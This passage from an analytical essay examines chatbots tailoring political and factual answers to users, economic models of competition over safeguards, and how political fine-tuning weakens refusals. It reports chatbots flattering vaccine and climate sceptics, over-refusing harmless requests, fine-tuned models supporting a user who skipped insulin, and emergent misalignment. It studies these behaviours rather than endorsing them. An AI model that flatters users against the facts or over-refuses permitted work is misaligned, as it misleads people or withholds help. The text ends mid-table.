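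Accommodation also can't explain all the differences in how models treat users. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) simulated left-leaning and right-leaning users who defended the same position for different reasons. For example, the left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and the right-leaning user because it is government overreach. The models were more receptive to the left-leaning user. Further training on different political texts could largely erase this preference or reverse it. The tests used open Qwen and Llama models, so the leading commercial chatbots may behave differently.

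### Where accommodation reaches facts

When a scripted user said that history judges the Nazis too harshly, all six systems Timoneda tested still called Nazism evil, however hard the user pressed.

On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers practically the same answer, but Grok did not. Its score for agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.64 out of 10 when it had no information about the user to 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down the danger, and about a quarter fully supported the sceptic's position. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved its responses back toward the consensus.

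Grok did worse on vaccine safety. A single AI judge scored it 6.98 when it had no information about the user, 5.21 with strong sceptics and 3.71 with moderate ones. Gemma refused to answer 47% of the time with strong vaccine sceptics and at most 5% of the time with anyone else, so it withheld the evidence most often from the users most likely to be wrong.

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues audited ChatGPT and Grok in longer arguments about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. A DeepSeek model played five characters, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and tried to persuade the chatbot without stating the character's ideology. The chatbots moved toward the character's view in 60–90% of conversations. That range is hard to interpret because DeepSeek itself judged when it had succeeded, and because some of the characters' views were correct.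 For example, a chatbot that agrees with a liberal character that American elections are secure may be giving the accurate answer rather than adjusting to the user.

The factual questions that followed each conversation are better evidence, since the right answer is the same for everyone. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT plainly said no to the most conservative character 60% to 70% of the time and to centrists and liberals over 85% of the time. The softer answers usually mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Grok showed a smaller gap, from roughly 65% to 75%. The characters' politics made little difference to either chatbot's written answers about the cause of global warming or whether vaccines do more harm than good.

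Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adjust their factual answers to a user's politics when the question leaves room to hedge. For example, a chatbot can acknowledge a worry about illegal voting without endorsing a false claim, but a yes-or-no question about vaccine harm leaves no such room. Grok's poor vaccine results in Timoneda's experiment don't fully fit this explanation. The two studies used different questions and were conducted several months apart, so Grok may have changed in the meantime.

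### Whether accommodation is a safety failure

When a chatbot adjusts its answer on a contested question of values to suit the user, it is mainly failing to be honest. A user who hears that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases will reasonably take this as the chatbot's considered view, and would probably trust it less after learning that it had told a conservative something else. This injures nobody, but if a parent skips a child's measles vaccine because a chatbot confirmed the parent's doubts, the child may be harmed, and the company's safeguards have failed. In Timoneda's data, Grok produced most of the serious failures of this kind.

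Encouragement to act is another concern. In Bisbee and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT encouraged the user to act in at least 66% of conversations, whatever the character's politics and tone. That figure includes implicit encouragement, and the labels recorded how explicit the encouragement was, not whether the action was dangerous. The finding is still worrying when a user believes that an election was stolen.

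It is unclear how often this affects real users. Bisbee and colleagues searched several hundred thousand real chatbot conversations and found only three users who explicitly called themselves conservative and 39 who called themselves liberal. Most people reveal far less about themselves to a chatbot than a scripted character does.

Quiet political slant may also have only a small effect on opinion. In the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations. But this is weak evidence about chatbots that keep telling users they are right, because this one contradicted them.

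### Hall's case for an open choice

Hall expects chatbots to reflect their users' politics one way or another, since refusing to do so is unhelpful and unpopular, and argues that users should make the choice themselves. The chatbot would give a neutral answer by default and label any slanted one. Hall sketches three versions:

- The chatbot answers and then offers a further analysis from a named political viewpoint.
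- It shows answers from different viewpoints side by side.
- The user picks a persona from a marketplace before asking anything political.

Each has practical problems. Users may ignore the offer, dislike reading two answers, or resent having to choose a persona when most of their conversations aren't about politics. A company that wrote the personas itself could also easily produce caricatures. Hall suggests that political groups could help write them, outsiders could submit their own, or companies could base them on the published texts and speeches of well-known politicians.

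Hall's main evidence is that people's considered preferences differ from their impulses. In the experiment with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. Hall also cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. A chatbot that guesses what users want will follow the impulse, while a menu at least gives them a moment to think. (Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes its own chatbot.)

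An obvious objection is that people will choose an echo chamber. In Harrison's article, Hall asked whether it is good if a chatbot picked for its values "only tells you things you already believe". The worry is reasonable, because most liberals and most conservatives in He and colleagues' experiment picked the chatbot on their own side, even though participants generally recognised which way each one leaned.

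Hall's proposal still looks better than having chatbots adjust to users' politics without telling them, which can create the same echo chamber. It is less clear that the proposal is better than giving everyone the same answer. Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that it may be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there.

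Chatbots may also reinforce users' existing views less than critics fear. Hvylya, citing a Financial Times analysis, reports that every major chatbot nudges users toward more moderate views, with Grok pulling toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. GPT's compromise answer to strong opponents of abortion fits that pattern, but Grok's near-total agreement with them does not.

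Letting users openly choose a chatbot's political stance could also keep that stance separate from its safeguards. Hall built a prototype that creates each persona by changing only the instructions sent to Google's Gemini, without retraining the model. A company could do the same without changing its rules on weapons or sexual images. The marketplace would need more care, because an outsider could submit a persona that promised both conservative opinions and "no censorship", and the company would have to decide which part to allow.

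## When competition over political stance would lower safeguards: the economics

Newspapers sold political slant long before chatbots existed, and economists have formal models of why. These models explain political slant fairly well, but they leave out safeguards because a slanted newspaper doesn't help readers do dangerous things like build a bomb. A model would have to include both slant and safeguards to show when competition over politics would also weaken safeguards.

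### Why competing newspapers slant the news

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) treat slant as a choice of which true details to print. In their example, two newspapers accurately report a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work and quotes a gloomy economist. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up 0.2 percentage points and quotes a cheerful strategist.

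Readers in the model dislike stories that contradict their beliefs, but they also dislike heavy slant because it hides facts. If all readers share a belief, the most profitable report lies somewhere between that belief and the facts. A second newspaper prints the same slant, so competition only lowers the price. Readers who want only information get unslanted news, even from a monopoly.

Competition makes slant worse when readers disagree. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006) reports Mullainathan's comparison of newspapers to sellers on a beach. Two sellers in the middle would compete only on price, so one moves left and the other right. In the model, the newspapers take positions more extreme than any reader's. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the papers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, because the distance between them lets both charge more.

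Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro give a different explanation in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want the truth but can't tell which newspapers are accurate, so they trust a newspaper more when its reports fit what they already believe. Suppose a chatbot user is 80% sure that a new law will raise rents, and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or useless (right half the time). The user's confidence that the chatbot is excellent rises from 50% to 62% if it agrees, and falls to 29% if it disagrees. A company that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to tell users what they expect to hear. This incentive weakens when users are likely to learn the truth later, and competition can also weaken it if a rival exposes the error.

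### What carries over to chatbots

He and colleagues' experiment suggests that the demand for agreeable answers carries over to chatbots. The reputation argument also carries over, but its force depends on the subject. Users find out quickly when a chatbot writes broken code, but they may never learn whether it was right about rents.

The prediction of extreme slant applies less well to chatbots. A newspaper prints one edition for everyone, while a chatbot can use accommodation to agree with users on both sides. The prediction also depends on prices. When one of Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers moves toward the centre, it gains readers but has to charge less, and that loss on price pushes the papers toward opposite extremes. A free chatbot has no price to cut, so it should move toward the centre, where it can reach more users. That fits the promises of balance from OpenAI and Google,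 which both offer free versions.

Mullainathan and Shleifer also expect rivals to move away from a partisan newcomer. If a left-wing newspaper enters a town, the moderate paper may shift to the right. By the same reasoning, Grok's rivals would have no reason to copy its politics, but this doesn't show what they would do about safeguards.

Slant also differs from weak safeguards because people can correct for it by using several products. Someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can recover the facts that each left out. But if one chatbot refuses to make a sexual image of a classmate and another agrees, the user still gets the image. The harm therefore depends largely on the most permissive product, even if only one company has weak safeguards.

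### A two-company example

Economists call products horizontally differentiated when users disagree about which is better because their tastes differ. The standard model comes from Harold Hotelling. The version below adds safeguards and uses numbers invented for illustration.

Two companies sell chatbots by subscription, one at the left end of a political line and the other at the right end. Users are spread evenly along the line, and each buys one chatbot. The strength of political taste, t, is the extra amount a user at one end would pay for the nearer chatbot. Each company then chooses strict or loose safeguards. Loose safeguards make a chatbot worth 3 more to every user, because it refuses fewer requests, but they cost the company a fixed amount L in lawsuits, fines and lost reputation.

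Let d be a company's lead in quality, which is 3 if it alone loosens, −3 if only its rival does, and 0 if both make the same choice. When both companies set their best prices, each charges t + d/3 and earns (t + d/3)²/(2t), minus L if it has loosened.

When t = 6 and both companies are strict, each charges 6, serves half the users and earns 3. If one company loosens its safeguards, it can raise its price to 7 and still increase its share to 58%, while its rival has to cut its price to 5. The table shows what a company earns in each case.

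| Company's own choice | Rival strict | Rival loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Loose, L = 0.5 | 3.58 | 2.50 |
| Loose, L = 1.5 | 2.58 | 1.50 |

When L is 0.5, each company earns more by loosening its safeguards, whatever its rival does, so both loosen and earn 2.50 each. They would earn 3 each if both stayed strict, so this is a race to the bottom. When L is 1.5, each company earns more by staying strict, whatever its rival does, so neither loosens. When L is between about 0.92 and 1.08, one company loosens and the other does better by staying strict.

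Stronger political taste barely changes this. If t doubles to 12, each strict company earns 6 instead of 3, because its users are more loyal and will pay more. But the gain from being the only company to loosen, before subtracting L, falls only from 1.08 to 1.04, because fewer users switch but each one who does is worth more. A country could therefore divide into firmly left-wing and right-wing chatbot users without much changing either company's incentive to drop its safeguards.

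Many people use chatbots for free, so companies compete for their attention instead of on price. Suppose each company earns a fixed 6 per user, perhaps from advertising. With t = 6, a company that loosens alone goes from 50% of users to 75% and gains 1.5 before liability. It gains more than in the subscription market because its strict rival can't respond by cutting its price. With t = 12, it reaches only 62.5% and gains 0.75. If the liability L is 1, the race happens when political taste is weak (t = 6) but not when it is strong (t = 12). Political loyalty can therefore protect safeguards when chatbots are free, because users who care a lot about politics are harder to win over with anything else.

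### What could start a race

The example assumes that every user values looser safeguards equally. In a free market, a company gains from loosening safeguards only if the change appeals to the marginal user, someone so close to indifferent between the two products that a small change would make them switch. If the people who most resent refusals already use the right-wing chatbot and would never leave, loosening its safeguards attracts no new users. It drives customers away if the marginal user is a parent or a business that worries about scandal.

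It also matters which refusals annoy the marginal user. Most people never ask for bomb instructions, so much of what they would gain from a looser chatbot probably comes from fewer over-refusals and political refusals. A company that can remove those without weakening its refusals of dangerous requests gets most of the gain in quality without the liability. Competition would therefore lower safeguards only if companies can't separate the two kinds of refusal, or don't try. The correlation in *Blind Refusal* suggests that separating them may be difficult.

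A brand can lead one company to loosen its safeguards without starting a race. With L at 1.5, both companies stayed strict before. If one of them has advertised its chatbot as uncensored, however, each refusal breaks a promise, so loosening is worth 4.5 to its potential users instead of 3. With t = 6, the branded company earns 3.19 by loosening and 3 by staying strict, so it loosens. Its rival's profit falls to 1.69, but the rival stays strict because loosening too would reduce its profit further, to 1.02.

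A niche entrant with little reputation to lose can have the same effect. If L is 0.5 for the entrant and 1.5 for an established company, the entrant loosens its safeguards, while the established company does better by staying strict. Real entrants are usually much smaller than in this example, but they can survive by being different. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) tested language models at Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. The best model depended on how many players were competing, and models that were worse on their own could still attract some players. The paper studied variety of content, but by the same logic a mediocre chatbot could keep customers by answering questions that others refuse.

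Cost limits this threat. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that only the largest companies and nation-states can afford the computing equipment needed to run a leading model. A small company can build on somebody else's model, as Truth Social did with Perplexity, but the supplier may impose its own safeguards.

### Companies that fall behind

In the subscription example, a company that is behind gains less from loosening its safeguards than one that starts level. If its chatbot is worth 3 less than its rival's, loosening adds 0.92 to its profit before liability, compared with 1.08 for the company that starts level. The trailing company has fewer customers and charges them less, so any improvement earns it less. It would need some other reason to take the risk, such as a smaller L or a large prize for finishing first. Either could apply to xAI, which has far fewer users than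 its main rivals.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race with such a prize. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But Unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner would lose everything. For someone who had always played Unsafe, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

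The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their opponent. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, and narrowly missed statistical significance there.

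The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Trailing players chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version that left out how the effects combine, players who were ahead, if anything, chose Unsafe slightly more often.

The copying result is more useful for judging whether rivals would follow a company that loosens its safeguards. It suggests that people may match a risky move even when they could lose their own winnings by doing so. However, every pair in the experiment competed, so the results can't show how the same people would have behaved without a rival. The players also risked only their own money, whereas an AI company's weak safeguards can injure other people.

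Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. With strong selection for success and a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy of always choosing Unsafe did best. At 90%, the best strategy was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. The risk has much the same effect as L in the two-company example, since a large enough private loss makes caution profitable.

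### Specialising in one kind of mistake

Besides over-refusing, a chatbot's safeguards can let a harmful request through, which might be called under-refusal. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) studies two companies whose AI models make two kinds of error and whose customers disagree about which is worse. The paper is about false positives and false negatives in general, so applying it to refusals goes beyond what it covers.

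Take one of Kumar's numerical examples and suppose that a cautious chatbot wrongly blocks 20% of harmless requests and answers 20% of harmful ones. A permissive chatbot blocks 10% and answers 30%. Some customers care only about the first error, some only about the second, and the rest spread evenly between. Each company then earns 0.050 per customer in the market. Kumar's formulas give the permissive company's revenue if it changes one error rate by five percentage points:

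| Change by the permissive company | Its revenue |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.050 |
| Over-refusal falls to 5% | 0.071 |
| Under-refusal falls to 25% | 0.046 |
| Under-refusal rises to 35% | 0.054 |

In this model, the less cautious company profits by getting better at what it already does best and loses money by fixing its weakness. It can even profit from answering more harmful requests, because safer behaviour would make the two chatbots more alike and force the companies to compete harder on price. The cautious company, by contrast, gains by becoming stricter about harm. The model therefore predicts that one company will be strict and the other loose, and that the strict company will have no reason to lower its safeguards to match its rival.

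The result depends heavily on prices and on the assumption that every customer buys from one of the two companies. If both chatbots cost the same fixed amount, the permissive company gains users by fixing either error. Kumar also assumes that both errors harm the customer, as a faulty diagnostic tool's errors would harm a doctor. Over-refusal does harm the customer, but the victim of an under-refusal is often somebody else. The person who asked for the image of the classmate, for example, would see the refusal as the mistake.

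### Competition that serves the user

Some recent theory gives more reason for optimism. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether users can get good advice from companies with their own aims. They imagine a doctor who consults medical chatbots sponsored by drug companies. Each sponsor wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Because the sponsors are biased toward different drugs, their biases cancel out when their aims are averaged, leaving the doctor's own goal of treating patients well.

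The general condition for competition to produce good advice is that the user's interests are close to some weighted average of the companies' interests. In one version of the model, each company commits to a way of answering, and the user picks the chatbot that helps most. If the user were getting poor advice, any company could win the user by offering ideal advice. Because the user's interests are close to an average of the companies' interests, a change that helps the user enough must also help at least one company. That company would make the offer, so the poor advice can't last. If the user's interests differ from this average by at most ε, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned chatbot.

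Political biases could cancel out across companies. If one company wants good decisions and Democratic votes, and another wants good decisions and Republican votes, the average of their aims is just good decisions. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the companies share, such as a profit motive to keep people talking.

Collina and colleagues tested the averaging idea with 100 variations of a prompt that told a model how to judge moral scenarios or rate films. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single version on the moral scenarios and at least 71% less on the films. In a separate test on opinion polls, combinations of nine language models matched individual people's answers better than any one model did. These tests show that different biases can offset each other, but they don't show that real companies would compete as the theory requires. The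 theory also assumes that users know how each chatbot will behave and make the best possible use of it.

The original model has one user, or many with identical interests. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users whose interests differ. If companies can answer each user differently, competition gives every user nearly the best advice that the companies' shared information allows, under a similar condition on their interests. But if each company must offer the same chatbot to everyone, all users can end up with useless advice.

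For example, suppose that in an election one company wants left-wing voters to be well informed, but cares even more that right-wing voters stay at home. A second company wants the reverse. If each company offers everyone the same chatbot, any useful information about the election reaches both groups, so each company prefers to give none. With personalised chatbots, each company can inform the voters it favours. The other company gains nothing by withholding information from those voters, because they would use the first company's chatbot.

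This result does not defend accommodation, because users in the model care about making good decisions and gain nothing from hearing that they were right. A chatbot that tells vaccine sceptics what they want to hear would not meet the model's standard if the sceptics want their children to stay healthy.

Both papers measure success by the user's own interests, so their guarantees don't cover anyone else. If a user wants a sexual image of a classmate, a chatbot perfectly aligned with that user would supply it. Competition that serves users better could therefore weaken safeguards.

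### Accuracy and harm to people who are not users

On questions of fact, the philosopher Dan Williams expects chatbots to "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after social media gave influence to the public at the expense of experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams calls this a "technocratising" force, a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*.

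The argument rests on the size of the market. As Hvylya summarizes it, a partisan can post falsehoods to admirers on social media with few consequences, but a chatbot that was as unreliable would lose users. AI companies want customers from every country and political camp, and those customers need answers that work. Williams's main example is Grok. A study cited in the essay found that Grok's fact checks on X roughly matched those of professional fact-checkers when it could search the web, and that it labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. Williams concedes that this may be temporary but doubts that a company can build a highly capable system that also reliably produces conspiracy theories.

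This argument is persuasive for questions where users notice mistakes and are harmed by them. It is weaker for the political claims that Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory covers, since users may never discover the error and may trust a chatbot more when its answers match their mistaken beliefs. Grok's answers to vaccine sceptics in Timoneda's experiment suggest that a company can sell a chatbot worldwide and still let it compromise on factual accuracy.

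For refusals of harmful requests, competition can instead lower safeguards. Correct instructions for making a bomb are more dangerous than wrong ones. A realistic sexual image of a classmate harms her more than a crude one and better satisfies the user who asked for it. The market rewards the company for pleasing that user, while the harm falls on the classmate, who isn't part of the transaction.

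In the two-company example, when L is 0.5 and both companies loosen their safeguards, prices return to 6, users together gain 3 in value, and the companies together lose 1. The race to the bottom therefore leaves companies and users better off by a combined 2. It does damage overall only if other people suffer more than 2 in uncompensated harm, which a study of user satisfaction would miss.

A broad market gives outsiders some protection. When hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, many of its potential victims, along with their parents and employers, are customers too. They can stop using it, and a scandal can persuade others to do the same. But this protection covers only harms that people can trace to the product. A sexual image known to come from a chatbot may become news, while a fraud victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote the message.

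The remaining protection is the law, which can raise L by making companies pay for harm to people who never used their products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Where companies face little legal liability, L consists mostly of bad publicity and lost customers, and it can differ greatly between a company with a reputation to protect and one that advertises its contempt for caution. Legal liability could reduce that difference without restricting what a chatbot may tell users about politics.

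## Whether changing a model's politics weakens its other safeguards

In the two-company example, a company loosens its safeguards on purpose because it expects to profit. It could also weaken them by accident. A company that wants only a more conservative chatbot might retrain it on conservative answers and later discover that the chatbot also helps people write threats. If such accidents are common, political branding will weaken safeguards even at companies that want to keep them.

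The risk depends largely on how the company changes the chatbot's politics. System prompts and filters don't change the model itself, and the company can quickly undo changes to them. Fine-tuning does change the model, and it often affects behavior well beyond the subject of the training examples. No published study seems to have changed only a model's political stance and compared how often it refused harmful requests before and after, so the evidence comes from studies that each measured part of the problem.

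### System prompts

A system prompt mainly affects how readily a model refuses, and has less effect on how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, according to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). Suppose a chatbot refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones. An instruction to be less cautious might change those numbers to 80 and 5. The chatbot still tells the two apart about as well as before, but it now answers 15 more of the harmful requests. A company that writes "never dodge a question" into its system prompt therefore risks making the chatbot refuse fewer harmful requests as well as fewer political ones. An instruction about how to discuss taxes is less likely to affect other refusals.

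Political instructions can still affect judgements about harm. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers gave models personas with extreme political views and had them classify content as harmful or harmless. Overall accuracy barely changed, but personas with different ideologies differed in how readily they labelled content harmful. This is only indirect evidence about refusals, because the models were judging text rather than deciding whether to answer a request.

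Prompts seem to keep a political change closer to its intended subject than fine-tuning does. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) put five example answers about economics into a system prompt and compared the result with fine-tuning on the full set of examples. The prompt produced most of the same shift on new economics questions but, with right-leaning examples, little of the shift that fine-tuning caused on other subjects. A system prompt can still do serious damage, as Grok's July 2025 instruction change showed, but the company can delete the sentence responsible.

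### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are harmless (Qi and colleagues, 2024). *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) notes that malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were the most vulnerable categories. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model that scolded the user for a harmful request, then made racist comments about international students when given the same request again. A company that tests its model only once after fine-tuning could easily miss such a problem.

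In the largest of these studies, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five harmless datasets. They counted a version's refusals as weakened if its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138.

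The effect depended heavily on the type of data. Three datasets contained general instructions with answers, and the other two contained maths problems and medical exam questions. In the main set of experiments, the instruction data weakened refusals in 54 of 63 models. The maths and medical data did so in only 3 of 42, and all three were versions of one model trained on maths. One Llama model originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. It complied with 34% to 59% after the fine-tuning runs that weakened its refusals, and with at most 1.4% after the other runs.

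Cao and colleagues then tested whether the weakened models still contained information about which requests were harmful. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect harmful requests in each original model, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well in all 138 versions as in the originals. Just before the answer began, however, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. The information was therefore still present when the request ended, though the probe can't show whether the models used it. This is mildly encouraging for companies, because a repair may only need to link that information to refusal again, without reteaching the model what is harmful.

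A company that wants to change its chatbot's politics would probably train it on questions with model answers, which are more like the instruction data than the maths problems. The chatbot might therefore become less likely to refuse harmful requests, for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. Using a small dataset would not remove the risk. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them within the first 200 examples. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies similarity between the new examples and the original safety-training data as an important factor, and the risk may be greater when the two are alike. Political examples could well resemble that data, since safety tuning covers subjects such as hate speech and extremism.

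These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try to restore the refusals afterwards. A large developer can repeat its safety tuning after changing a model's politics. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model and checks only whether its politics changed as intended is therefore the most likely to weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

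### Narrow training with wide effects

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that the discovery was accidental and argues for explaining the effect through the training data instead of attributing human motives to the model.

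Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that such training erodes earlier safety tuning rather than teaching the model something new. Giordani compared a coding model before safety training, after it, and after further training to write insecure code. The first and third versions gave a sample malicious answer similar probabilities, while the second gave it a much lower one. The misbehaviour did not spread when the same insecure code appeared in training as a response to users who wanted it for teaching. By analogy, teaching a chatbot to argue the conservative side on request might have fewer side effects than teaching it to volunteer conservative opinions, although this is speculative.

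Graham and colleagues tested whether ideology spreads in the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, and repeated some of the work on Google's Gemma-3. The main set had 200 questions about economics, answered from the right, from the left or in a balanced way. The answers were dry and factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

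Training the model on economics also shifted its politics on other subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers on those subjects moved an average of 0.19 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.17 to the left after left-leaning training. The shift reached criminal justice, the environment and even holiday plans, while answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved. Models trained on right-leaning economics also chose "right" and "clockwise" more often when asked about physical directions. Training on just 50 examples of workplace advice with a focus on diversity moved the model 0.15 to the left.

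Gemma-3 moved less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also reduced the spread. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning one remained significantly different in only two of ten categories. Maths scores for all the politically trained models stayed within a percentage point of the original's, so a company that checked only for lost ability would not have noticed these changes.

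Graham and colleagues measured safety mainly by how extreme the model's answers were and how firmly it pushed back against dangerous delusions. Neither measure counts refusals of harmful requests. To measure extremity, they used two sets of 85 questions, one probing hard-right views and the other hard-left views, and scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
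|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Training the model to lean right made its answers more extreme by about the same amount on hard-left questions as on hard-right ones. A shift in ideology alone would not do that. It looks more like a general loss of restraint, and is the study's best hint that changing a model's politics can damage its other safeguards. But a model can discuss extreme views more freely and still refuse to help build a bomb.

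The results on delusions come from training sets about health. In one, the researchers kept accurate food-safety advice but rewrote it in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. With another set, which contained false advice, the score fell to 0.10, and the model supported a user who had skipped insulin because of "blocked chakras". Since the change of tone alone weakened a safeguard, a company that trains its chatbot to sound bolder could weaken one too.

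### How precisely training can separate refusals

Training a model to refuse one kind of request can also make it more cautious about others. *Safety for Whom?* trained a small model to refuse harmful political persuasion. The model's unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26% to 0.14%, while its refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous rose from 2% to 74%. Political refusals and harm refusals are evidently connected in this model, since training on one changed the other so much.

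The connection weakened when the researchers added pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, refusals of harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 92% to 88%. A company can therefore train a model to distinguish the two fairly precisely by writing examples of both, although the model will refuse somewhat fewer harmful requests.

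Other work also suggests that a model's political behavior can be changed without weakening its other safeguards. In *Refusal Steering*, researchers removed almost all of a Chinese model's political refusals, and the model stayed safe on JailbreakBench, a test of harmful requests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of DeepSeek-R1 that answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and keep their reasoning ability. But reasoning tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and both projects made models willing to discuss politics without trying to give them a new political stance.

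### Raters and their guidelines

A company can also change a chatbot's politics by changing who ranks its answers or what rules they follow. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of safety training, to make models helpful, honest and harmless, correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, guidelines that move a model to the right would also make it worse at avoiding harm. This is plausible for the disputed rules on hateful content, but much less so for rules against giving bomb instructions, which neither party wants a chatbot to supply.

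Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how raters' politics affect the models trained on their ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender, then trained seven models separately on liberals' and conservatives' ratings. The liberal versions scored slightly higher for emotional awareness, by 0.049. The two versions did not differ significantly in toxicity.

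That is limited evidence against an automatic link between politics and safety. The political comparison used ratings of emotional awareness, so the training didn't use the raters' views on toxicity. Toxic language is also different from helping with a harmful request, and replacing the raters is different from rewriting their guidelines. In a separate experiment on toxicity ratings, keeping every rating when raters disagreed reduced toxicity about 53% more than following the majority did. A company that replaced a diverse group of raters with a like-minded one might lose some of that benefit, whatever the new raters' politics.

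### Filters

Filters allow the most precise changes, since they work outside the model and keep working even if fine-tuning damages its own refusals.

However, a filter catches only what its categories cover. *Safety for Whom?* notes that the election category in Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, covers false information about electoral systems and processes but not targeted manipulation. If political fine-tuning made a chatbot more willing to write manipulative messages, this category would not stop them. A company could also use a language model as its filter and give it the same political persona as the chatbot. The persona might then make the filter stricter or looser about harm, as personas did in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*.

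### Training a model to win an audience

A company that sells political answers may go beyond choosing a stance and train its chatbot on whatever its audience likes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the effects of training for approval on sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The study used two small open models, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Llama model from Meta. Each model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, picked the ones they preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages and, in a second version, also on the audience's reasons for its choices. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for falsehood and other harms.

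The table shows results for the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
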